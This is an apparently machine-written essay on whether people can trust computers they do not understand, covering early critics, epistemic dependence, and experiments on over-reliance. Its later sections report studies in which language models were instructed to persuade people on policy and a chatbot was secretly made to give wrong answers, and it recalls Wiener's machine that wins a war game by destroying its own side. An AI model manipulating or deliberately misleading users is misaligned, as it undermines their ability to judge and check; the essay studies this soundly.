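# Trusting computers without understanding them, and whether citizens can check what machines tell them

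## The early warnings about users who do not understand computers

Most people who act on a computer's output cannot say how the machine arrived at it. A bank clerk who turns down a loan because of a credit score, or a nurse who reads a dose off a screen, has to decide whether to trust somebody else's program. Since the 1960s a number of critics, some of whom built such programs, have called this dangerous. They feared that users might act on errors, and that officials and voters would take their facts from machines they could not question. Their examples came from chess, medicine, steelmaking and nuclear strategy. By the early 1990s the discussion had extended to politics, and some hoped that an intelligent system might detect contradictions in what politicians said.

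One case in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, comes from a 1977 *New Scientist* report on Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company that set out in the 1970s to automate a hot-strip mill. The mill runs a slab of hot steel through a series of rollers, each of which presses it thinner. Every roller has to turn faster than the one before it, and an error in the speeds can cause an expensive stoppage of the whole line. Engineers had accurate mathematical models of the process, so the company gave control to a computer. The results were still disappointing, and the company kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault. The operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was running the line as accurately as its designers had intended. They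 learned from this to stand back, but then failed to step in when the computer did need correcting.

The account includes both mistakes that a user can make, but it is second-hand and gives no figures, so it cannot show how often either happened. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, measured by the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting a machine's output when it is right, measured by the share of right outputs that the user rejects. Suppose a machine gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts 81 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 9 out of 90, or 10 per cent, and her over-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Each rate means little without the other. A colleague who accepts everything has an under-reliance of zero and an over-reliance of 100 per cent, although he goes wrong only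 ten times in a hundred.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. A pilot shows automation bias if she believes a faulty instrument although she can see the ground approaching. A passenger without a window who believes the same instrument is also over-relying on it, but this isn't automation bias because he has no contrary evidence to neglect.

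### What the user does not know

A user who does "not understand computers" may not know how the machine works, how often it errs, or the subject on which it gives answers. The early critics did not always distinguish between these. The Hoogovens operators knew steel but did not understand what the control program was doing, so they had no sense of when it was likely to fail. A patient who consults a diagnosis program usually understands neither the program nor medicine.

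Each kind of ignorance can occur without the others. Many people know from long use that a railway clock keeps good time but could not explain how it works. A programmer may know every line of a program but have no record of how it performs outside the laboratory. Each kind therefore needs a different remedy. A user who learns how a machine works still does not know how often it is wrong, and she cannot tell from a published error rate whether a particular answer is wrong. Someone who knows the subject can sometimes see that an answer is absurd without knowing anything about the machine.

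### Handing over the decision

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and spent his last years worrying about what people would do with it. He published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) in *Science*. His short book *God & Golem, Inc.* followed in 1964, just after his death. It grew out of lectures he had given at Yale and in Paris in 1962, according to Crichton's review, *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*.

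In the book Wiener described a kind of engineer and manager, the gadget worshipper, who admires machines for their speed, accuracy and obedience. Wiener suspected that such people also wish to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to chance, to their superiors, or to "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand but which has a presumed objectivity". He compared this to the custom of issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad, so that no man need know that he fired a fatal shot. On this account the user's ignorance is convenient to him, because if he understood the machine he would have to answer for what it did.

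Wiener conceded that this motive is hard to establish in any concrete case, and he supported the claim with legends and analogies. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reprints a similar warning from October 1964, in which Gilbert Burck, a staff writer at *Fortune*, wrote that the computer would "beguile" people into giving up their duty to make the important decisions. A quarter of a century after Wiener, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) described backing up bureaucratic decisions by appeal to an infallible computer as an already traditional practice. Rosenberg expected expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules and reason from them, to extend the practice because people would mistake one program's version of a contested field for the knowledge itself.

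Wiener's more technical argument is about when a person can discover that something has gone wrong. People ordinarily reach their goals by feedback, comparing their results so far with what they expected and turning back if the two do not match. When the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. The danger is greater because a machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. A machine programmed to win a war game will win by the rules of the game, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless somebody has written survival into the definition of victory. Wiener doubted that fail-safe devices would solve the problem, because an engineer can design a pump to break down harmlessly only if he has already recognised the danger.

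He still saw uses for computers. He proposed keeping an expert linguist as a critic of machine translation, who would choose among the machine's alternative renderings sentence by sentence. He also described a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine translates the Danish back, and an English reader compares the result with the original. He thought a good translation must pass this test, but that passing might not be enough. He was more severe about medicine. A machine might pick out facts for the doctor, he thought, but a policy of letting it complete the diagnosis without the doctor would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

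A few weeks before his death, Norbert Wiener said in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. He guessed that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and complained that many buyers wanted the machine to supply intelligence they lacked. Some generals hoped for a machine that would tell them when to press the nuclear button. He thought they needed one that would work out what would happen if they pressed it, under many different circumstances, and warn them when not to.

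### Programs that no one understands any longer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations. In its best-known version, it played a psychotherapist, picking a keyword out of the user's sentence and turning the sentence into a question. Van Emden and Vellino note that some admittedly naive test subjects mistook the program for a human being. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he was more troubled by the behavior of people who knew better. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

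This famous anecdote is not a case of over-reliance as defined above, because ELIZA made hardly any claims that could be wrong and the secretary acted on none of them. She treated a simple program as a confidant even though she had every opportunity to know how it worked, which casts some doubt on the idea that explaining how a program works makes users more cautious.

Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum argued that experts, too, can lack an understanding of the computer systems they work on. Teams of programmers write large systems over many years, and by the time an organisation depends on one, most of the original programmers have left. Their successors patch the system without understanding the whole, so users have no expert to ask about how it works. Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who wrote widely on artificial intelligence, described the same condition in a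 paper collected by Trappl and Vasko (1983), in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. She added that expert systems in particular tend towards this condition because their builders extend them by adding rules one at a time. Past a certain number, the interactions between the rules become too hard to control, and the system becomes both less reliable and harder to understand.

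Der Spiegel (1987) interviewed Weizenbaum together with Klaus Haefner, a German computer scientist who welcomed the computerised society. When the interviewers remarked that programmers often cannot check the complicated operations of their own programs, even Haefner agreed that people kept building systems too complicated to understand, and said a computer is dangerous if it calculates unpredictably. The two men disagreed over Weizenbaum's claim that a person's experience cannot be put into a computer as experience, because in the machine it becomes arbitrary data. Weizenbaum also argued that even an ordinary result needs a person to give it meaning. If a computer works through a huge differential equation and prints the number 17, he said, the number is informative only to somebody who can relate it to the problem.

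Weizenbaum concluded from this that there are tasks people should not give to computers at all, and this view separates him most clearly from the other critics. In his book he names two kinds of application that people should avoid or approach with the utmost caution. He called the first kind "simply obscene", in a passage that Rosenberg quotes, and gave the example of a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He also included in this kind any project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving respect, understanding and love between people. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee.

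Weizenbaum would have found a computer psychotherapist obscene even if it never gave a bad answer, so neither a better program nor a fall in over-reliance would have changed his mind. His complaint about incomprehensible programs is different, because it would lose much of its force if somebody found a way to write large programs that people could follow.

Somebody must also be able to keep a task from computers, and many of Weizenbaum's colleagues thought that hopeless. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the same institute, had told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people could only build dams and waterworks to control the flow. Wiener took a middle view in the same magazine, arguing that nobody can unlearn how to build a computer, but that a country that has made a new weapon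 need not use it at once.

Weizenbaum himself replied in a lecture at Klagenfurt in February 1990, *"Künstliche Intelligenz" als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*. He argued that scientists have time for only a tiny fraction of the questions they could investigate, so they are always choosing, and the values that guide their choices come from the society around them. Refusing a question, such as how to build an atomic bomb the size of a fountain pen, is therefore no special violation of the freedom of research, he concluded. This is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it doesn't answer Fano's practical point, since a laboratory that declines a project cannot make other laboratories decline it.

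### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, blamed the way people wrote programs. He took Hoogovens as a warning for air-traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power stations, all of which need human supervision. He argued that if programmers aim only at performance, even an expert will probably be unable to understand the system's behaviour, and therefore unable to supervise it. He turned to chess endgames to study the problem on a small scale.

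His main example was a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had no complete set of rules for playing this ending well, so he had the machine work out what to do in every possible position. Michie (1985) explains in *Human Window on the World* that the machine worked backwards, taking each position and finding the best move that could have led to it. This produced a table of about four million entries, each pairing a position with the best move. To play, the program looks up the current position and makes the move listed for it.

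The side with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human defender. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times to win against the table and failed. They wanted to know the ideas behind the machine's defence, but Thompson could not tell them and the program could not provide an explanation. Michie wrote that "the program has no conceptual interface". The table contained only moves, with no ideas, goals or themes.

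His diagnosis rests on a trade-off between memory and calculation. The table is at one extreme, needing a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. A person could use it, printed out like a telephone directory, but would not learn why a move is good. At the other extreme is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every sequence of moves and replies. It needs little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. A person can read the program and see that it is correct, but could never carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and countermoves. Van Emden and Vellino use Michie's terms for the two properties: the table is human-executable but not human-intelligible, and the search is human-intelligible but not human-executable. The human window is the range of equally correct programs between these extremes that have both properties.

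There are two ways to reach it. One is to start from the search. A chess expert can break the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then has to search only as far as the next goal, and it can give that goal as the reason for its move. The other is to start from the table. A learning program can look for features shared by all the positions that call for the same move, and replace thousands of entries with one rule. Michie (1982) discussed one such program, Quinlan's ID3, which produces decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about a position. Its test material included patterns from another ending that chess masters recognise easily but programmers had found practically impossible to write down.

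Van Emden and Vellino argue that such a redesign saves money in this ending, though one would expect it to reduce performance. The table wastes memory and the full search wastes processing, so a buyer who had to pay for both would spend least on one of the programs in between. They admit that this requires an idealised market, since any real computer now has room for four million entries. The argument is also weaker for chess as a whole. A complete table of some 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions is not feasible, and grandmaster-strength programs do mix memory with calculation, but the ones they discuss could not explain their moves, so cost may move a program away from the extremes without bringing it into the window.

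The chess table also shows less about danger than Michie's use of it suggests. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and the table had none, so a beginner who followed it blindly would have played perfectly. The harm in such a case comes from rejecting correct outputs. Van Emden and Vellino observe that a grandmaster with a good move in mind will probably not give it up because a computer displays a better one, but might do so if the computer could supply reasons. Michie had to return to the steel mill for an example of the harm done by trusting a machine that is wrong.

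### A user who can answer back

Boden shared Michie's interest in programs that explain themselves, but she considered them from the public's point of view. In the paper that Trappl and Vasko collected, she welcomed much that Weizenbaum would have rejected. She thought it an advantage that people would depend less on doctors and lawyers if a nurse or general practitioner could consult a medical program, and a citizen a legal one. She saw danger in programs that were inadequate or poorly understood, and thought it grew as more people used them in place of professional advice. She asked for careful monitoring of such programs' performance, documentation that makes clear what a program does and how, and wider education in computing.

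Boden called for that education partly because much of the public took artificial intelligence to show that human beings are mere machines without choice or responsibility, a belief she thought both false and socially harmful. Her criticism of the expert systems of the day suggests another use for it. When asked to explain a conclusion, these systems could only list the rules that had led to it. They could not adjust the explanation to what users already knew, and users could not put forward their own conclusions for criticism, as a student can with a teacher. Boden wanted a conversation in which users could object, which requires them to know enough to form an objection.

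Her concerns expose a limit in Michie's remedy, which is that his window suits an expert. Hans Berliner can judge whether "Drive the enemy king to the edge of the board" fits the position. Someone who barely knows the moves may find it just as convincing when it is wrong. An intelligible program helps users understand how the machine works, but it may leave them knowing no more about the subject.

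Boden also reported that, according to studies of eye movements, expert radiologists do not scan X-rays the way they say they do. The best specialists often cannot describe how they reach their conclusions, yet hospitals rely on them, which complicates any demand for explanations. Boden's own remedy is limited because, as she noted, even computer scientists do not fully understand some of the old, large systems. A course in computing will not enable a citizen to question a program that its own maintainers cannot follow, unless the people who wrote it left a clear account of what it does.

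## Is it a mistake to trust a machine one does not understand?

The early warnings about computers rest on an argument that the critics seldom wrote out in full. It has five premises:

1. Most citizens do not understand the machines they consult.
2. Whoever does not understand a machine cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones.
3. So these citizens accept both.
4. The errors then spread, and so does the slant of whoever controls the machine.
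5. This harms society as well as the user.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. People judge dentists and banks without understanding dentistry or banking, and if they can judge machines the same way, the argument is much weaker.

### Processes that nobody can follow

Premise 1 is true, and some philosophers defend a stronger version of it. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know, at the time, every element of it that bears on whether she should believe the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He argued that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to everyone, because it is too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow. Better management might fix the opacity that Weizenbaum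 had blamed on departed programmers and years of patching, but it would not fix the kind Humphreys described.

Julian Newman disagrees. He thinks opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, and that a program with a clear modular structure need not be opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), who discuss his view in *Grounds for Trust*, answer that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a system from people working on another. They grant that a very short program can be transparent. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step by which it prints "hello world", but doing this for a long program would take more time than anyone has. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity of machine learning does not come from the user's limitations. If so, the computing lessons that Boden recommended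 would not remove it.

Opaque processes also existed long before computers. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people have no access to many of their own brain processes but can track what goes in and what comes out. Anyone who refused on principle to trust opaque processes would have to stop trusting their own memory. Premise 1 is therefore a problem only if premise 2 is also true.

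### Experts one cannot assess

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. Epistemic dependence is believing something on someone else's word because one cannot assess the reasons for it. Hardwig imagined a layman who has not made the necessary inquiry and could not make it, and who cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thought the layman's belief could still be rational if he had good reasons to believe that the expert had good reasons. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could examine only a shrinking share of what was known.

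Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his illness and makes his own diagnosis has replaced a better judgement with a worse one. The patient may raise objections, but he has to let the doctor judge them. Hardwig did allow a layman to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

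Scientists also depend on work they do not fully understand. Hardwig gave the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. No single person had all the evidence, but the team had it between them. Hardwig held that an appeal to authority is sound only if the chain of people relying on one another ends with somebody who has the evidence.

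A computer may give an answer without anyone knowing the reasons for it. Thompson could not give the reason for any move in his chess table, and the table did not contain reasons either. But he could explain how he had computed the table, which was a good reason to believe that the moves were right. Hardwig's defence therefore extends to a machine if somebody has good reason to think the machine is reliable, even if nobody knows the reasons for a particular answer. The user then depends on the people who built or tested the machine.

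Hardwig also claimed that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but accepts the rest of Hardwig's argument. If Almassi is right, a user who knows that a machine is usually correct has some evidence for its latest answer, so her trust looks less like an act of faith.

### What a novice can find out

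Hardwig called the layman's trust blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that this conceded too much to the sceptic, and asked what a novice could learn about two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- the agreement of other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including diplomas;
- their interests and biases;
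- their track records.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a minister has contradicted herself about taxes. The chatbot's answer is yes, and the minister's office denies it. The voter can look for all five kinds of evidence, but they are worth less here than they would be in a disagreement between two human experts.

A novice can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because many of their premises come from the expert's field. Goldman pointed out that she may still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and may reasonably infer that the better debater knows more. He added that quick, smooth replies might also be a sign of expertise, but a poor one, since lawyers can coach witnesses to give them. They are no sign of expertise in a language model, which produces false paragraphs as quickly and fluently as true ones. It can also reply to any objection,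 whether or not a good reply exists. The answer to the voter's question is easier to check, however, because she can look up and read the two statements if the chatbot quotes them with their dates.

Agreement can be worth a great deal or nothing. Goldman showed this with Bayes's rule, which governs how far new evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. Call the claim H and the expert X. The weight that X's opinion lends to H is the ratio

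P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, one multiplies this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement changes nothing. Y's agreement also changes nothing if he follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when H is false. Suppose a program reports a contradiction in 90 per cent of the cases where there is one and in 30 per cent of the cases where there is none. Its report has a weight of 3, which would raise a voter's probability that there is a contradiction from 50 to 75 per cent. The same report from a second program of equal quality, with independent errors, would raise it to 90 per cent. Another copy of the first program would leave it at 75. Two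 chatbots trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between, and she has no easy way to find out where.

Appraisals carry over better from human experts to machines. A laboratory or public body can test a machine and publish the results. A voter can then use them much as she would use an expert's diploma. But a diploma usually indicates general competence, while a program may pass a hard examination and then fail on a question that most people would find easier.

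A machine's owner may have a lot at stake in its answers, even though the machine itself has no career to protect. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders can often discover such interests without knowing anything about the field, and the voter can find out who owns a chatbot more easily than how it works. It is much harder to establish whether the owner's interests have affected the chatbot's answers about taxes.

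Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that she can check some of an expert's past answers even in a field she does not know, because a question that is beyond her at one time may be within her reach at another. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can tell that the car now starts. Track records are easier to compile for machines than for human experts, because a tester can put ten thousand old questions to a program and count the errors, while a juror cannot collect an expert witness's past mistakes.

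Some philosophers doubt that a novice should try to choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that judging the experts is more promising than judging the issue, but recommends giving up the problem as he posed it. Hardwig advised a layman whose experts disagree to suspend belief or, if that is impossible, to choose on a basis that he admits is not rational.

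### A track record instead of understanding

Durán and Formanek based their reply to Humphreys on Goldman's older theory of process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, but one from an unreliable machine is just luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and the process in it is a computer simulation. A researcher is justified in believing the simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time, and she does not have to follow its steps.

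On Goldman's theory, she would not even have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists do argue about their methods. They name four sources of reasons for thinking a process reliable. The first is verification and validation, which compare the program with the mathematics it is supposed to carry out, and its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether the same result appears in all of them. The other two are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the same approach to algorithms in general, using evidence from outside the algorithm instead of insight into its workings.

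Nearly all of this is work for specialists. A citizen can use a track record without understanding the machine, but she normally has to take the record itself from somebody else, which leaves her in the position of Hardwig's layman. She is probably still better off than if she relied on the machine alone, because testers can give reasons for their findings and rival testers can show when they are wrong.

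A record also covers only the kind of question tested and the version of the program used in the test. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees about a treatment with a medical system that its makers keep updating. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that the more reliable of the two should prevail, but the paper concludes that the theory cannot currently settle the conflict.

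The more serious gap is between knowing that a machine is reliable and knowing that a particular answer is right. A user who knows that 95 answers in 100 are right has an excellent reason to consult the machine, but can't tell from this which five are wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore describes reliability as giving "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn, and that evidence has to come from something other than the machine's average accuracy. Hardwig, Goldman and the reliabilists show that a novice can often tell a good machine from a bad one. But premise 2 is about telling good outputs from bad ones when both come from the same machine, and there it is largely right, unless the user knows the subject or has some way to check.

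### When checking pays

Even so, premise 3 does not follow. Someone who cannot tell good outputs from bad could reject them all, or she could accept them all knowing that some are wrong. Accepting them may be sensible. If 95 answers in 100 are right and she has no better source, she will be wrong only five times in 100 by accepting everything. Experiments are needed to find out how often people accept wrong answers, but a high rate would not by itself prove them foolish.

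Her other choice is to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. On average the check saves her p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a household uses a program to fill in a tax form, and a mistake would cost it 200 pounds. The program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a check finds six errors in ten. The check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 pounds, which is perhaps enough to justify spending half an hour with the instructions. If the program improves until it is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, the same check is worth up to 60 pence, and a sensible person will probably not bother.

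Improving a program can lead to more errors reaching other people. Suppose a check costs the household 3 pounds and catches 60 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error costs it 200 pounds. Checking is then worthwhile only while the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or 2.5 per cent. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the household checks, and 1.2 per cent of its answers are wrong and uncaught. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent, the household stops checking, and the full 2 per cent go uncaught. The household is better off, because its average cost per answer, including checks and mistakes, falls from 5.40 to 4 pounds, but more errors reach the tax office than before.

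The household's calculation leaves out losses to other people. If every uncaught error also cost others 500 pounds, checking would be worthwhile overall at any error rate above about 0.7 per cent. Between 0.7 and 2.5 per cent, not checking serves each user's own interests but causes losses that cheap checks would have prevented.

Politics is the extreme case, because a single vote hardly ever decides anything. If a voter wrongly believes that the minister contradicted herself, the mistake costs the voter almost nothing, say 50 pence. If the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the voter uses the same check, the check is worth a penny and a half to her. She may still check out of curiosity or duty, but on this reckoning she will hardly ever do so out of self-interest.

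The rule also assumes that the user knows p and d, and a person who never checks cannot learn either from her own experience. She can rely on figures from people who do check, as most of us do when choosing restaurants, but if everyone does this, there will soon be no up-to-date figures. But the relevant p is the chance that this particular answer is wrong, so a user who knows something about the subject can check only the answers that look odd. Some machines can also lower c by supplying a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer easy to confirm.

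### Who is persuaded, and for whom

Premise 4 covers the spread of errors, which may push different people in different directions, and of slant, which pushes them all the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026, bears on how far a slant might push people. It compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

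In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The models beat every group of people, leading ordinary people recruited online by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. The models' advantage over the coached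 debaters vanished only when the researchers limited the models to about 50 words a message, sent after a minute and a half.

Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words a message in less than a second. A conversation contained about 37 claims that a fact-checker could test, compared with 12 under the limits. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims predicted persuasion closely (an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Thirteen averages are not enough to show what caused the persuasion, and the limits changed length and speed together. Listeners' feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

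That last figure supports premise 2, at least where people have only a conversation to go on. But it is weak evidence about trust in machines, because the participants did not know what they were talking to. They were responding to a large number of arguments, and could not have been deferring to a computer's reputation for objectivity, as Wiener's gadget worshippers did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

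Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations, like those of people who consult a chatbot every day, would sustain the effect.

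*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier research by Lin and colleagues, which also found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Some studies found that tailoring messages to the individual had a marked effect, while others found a small one. There is therefore less evidence that machines persuade voters by exploiting their private weaknesses than that they do so by overwhelming them with claims.

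These experiments show what a slanted machine could do. They are not evidence that any company tells its models to persuade customers, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that control of a model might matter even if everybody had equal access to it, because the supplier can decide which positions the model will argue for and so favour one side of a contest in which both sides use it.

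### Harm beyond the user

Premise 5 requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have heard. Much human political advocacy is selective or misleading, as Hackenburg and colleagues remark. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a rich one. Citizens who switched from a partisan newspaper to a fairly accurate chatbot could end up better informed, even if none of them ever checked an answer.

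The comparison should consider how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. If a thousand local advisers each have a 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong closing time for the polls, on average fifty will get it wrong, and their clients may well hear the right time from a neighbour. If everyone instead gets the same answer from one program with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the expected number of misinformed voters is unchanged, but they are all misinformed in the same election. This would happen in one election in twenty on average, and neighbours could not correct one another because they would all have the same wrong time.

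## Do people accept wrong answers from machines?

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that people who cannot tell a machine's good outputs from its bad ones accept both. Psychologists test this by making a machine give wrong answers on purpose, so they know which answers users should reject. They can then measure the share of wrong answers that people accept, called over-reliance, or compare these people with others who do the same task without the machine. Over-reliance alone doesn't show how many mistakes the machine caused, because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake unaided.

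### Warnings that the gauges contradicted

In the 1990s researchers looked for over-reliance in cockpits, where computers had begun to plan routes and detect faults as well as fly the plane. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid was not completely reliable, but the gauges and the map were always right.

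The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions at other times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, and only one of them obeyed none. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. The commission errors are a clear case of automation bias, because accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid.

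Even so, students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid's value depends on which events people get wrong, since shutting down a healthy engine is worse than missing a few waypoints. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports a test in which virtually all the professional pilots also shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although they had been reminded that there were five other indicators to consult.

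Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, also studied professional pilots, who flew scenarios in which the automation failed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who obeys a false warning may not have looked at the other instruments, may have looked and dismissed them, or may have looked without taking in what they showed. These false memories make it hard to learn from the pilot which of these happened.

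### Calculators with false results

Unlike pilots, who have several instruments to watch, the students in *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) did ordinary arithmetic with no time limit. In the first experiment, 120 students used an on-screen calculator that added 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems. In one, they worked out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. In the other, they divided a tuition bill of 6,766 dollars by 12 credit hours, and it showed 648 instead of 563.83. Half of the students got the same sums without the story.

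LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or gave the right answer instead of the calculator's wrong one. Among those who used the calculator, 20 out of 94 were suspicious about the subtraction and 8 out of 109 about the division. Only 4 of the 120 students mentioned suspicion when the researchers invited comments at the end.

In a second experiment, with 120 other students, the calculator added 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114. Now 53 out of 87 users were suspicious about the subtraction, but still only 16 out of 110 about the division. Students were more suspicious when the problems were stories than when they were bare numbers. They apparently noticed some absurd results but seldom checked a result that looked possible. They also missed some absurd results. For example, only 26 of the 99 users showed any suspicion when the calculator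 gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45.

The students may have been reasonable not to check, since an ordinary calculator is so reliable that checking it is rarely worthwhile. But the researchers meant the false results to represent typing errors and wrongly chosen procedures, where the calculator works properly but still shows the wrong answer to the problem.

### Following a chatbot

A chatbot makes mistakes more often than a calculator does, and it gives reasons for its wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, to test how people treat a chatbot's answers. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

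The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could freely consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. They followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to avoid being misled.

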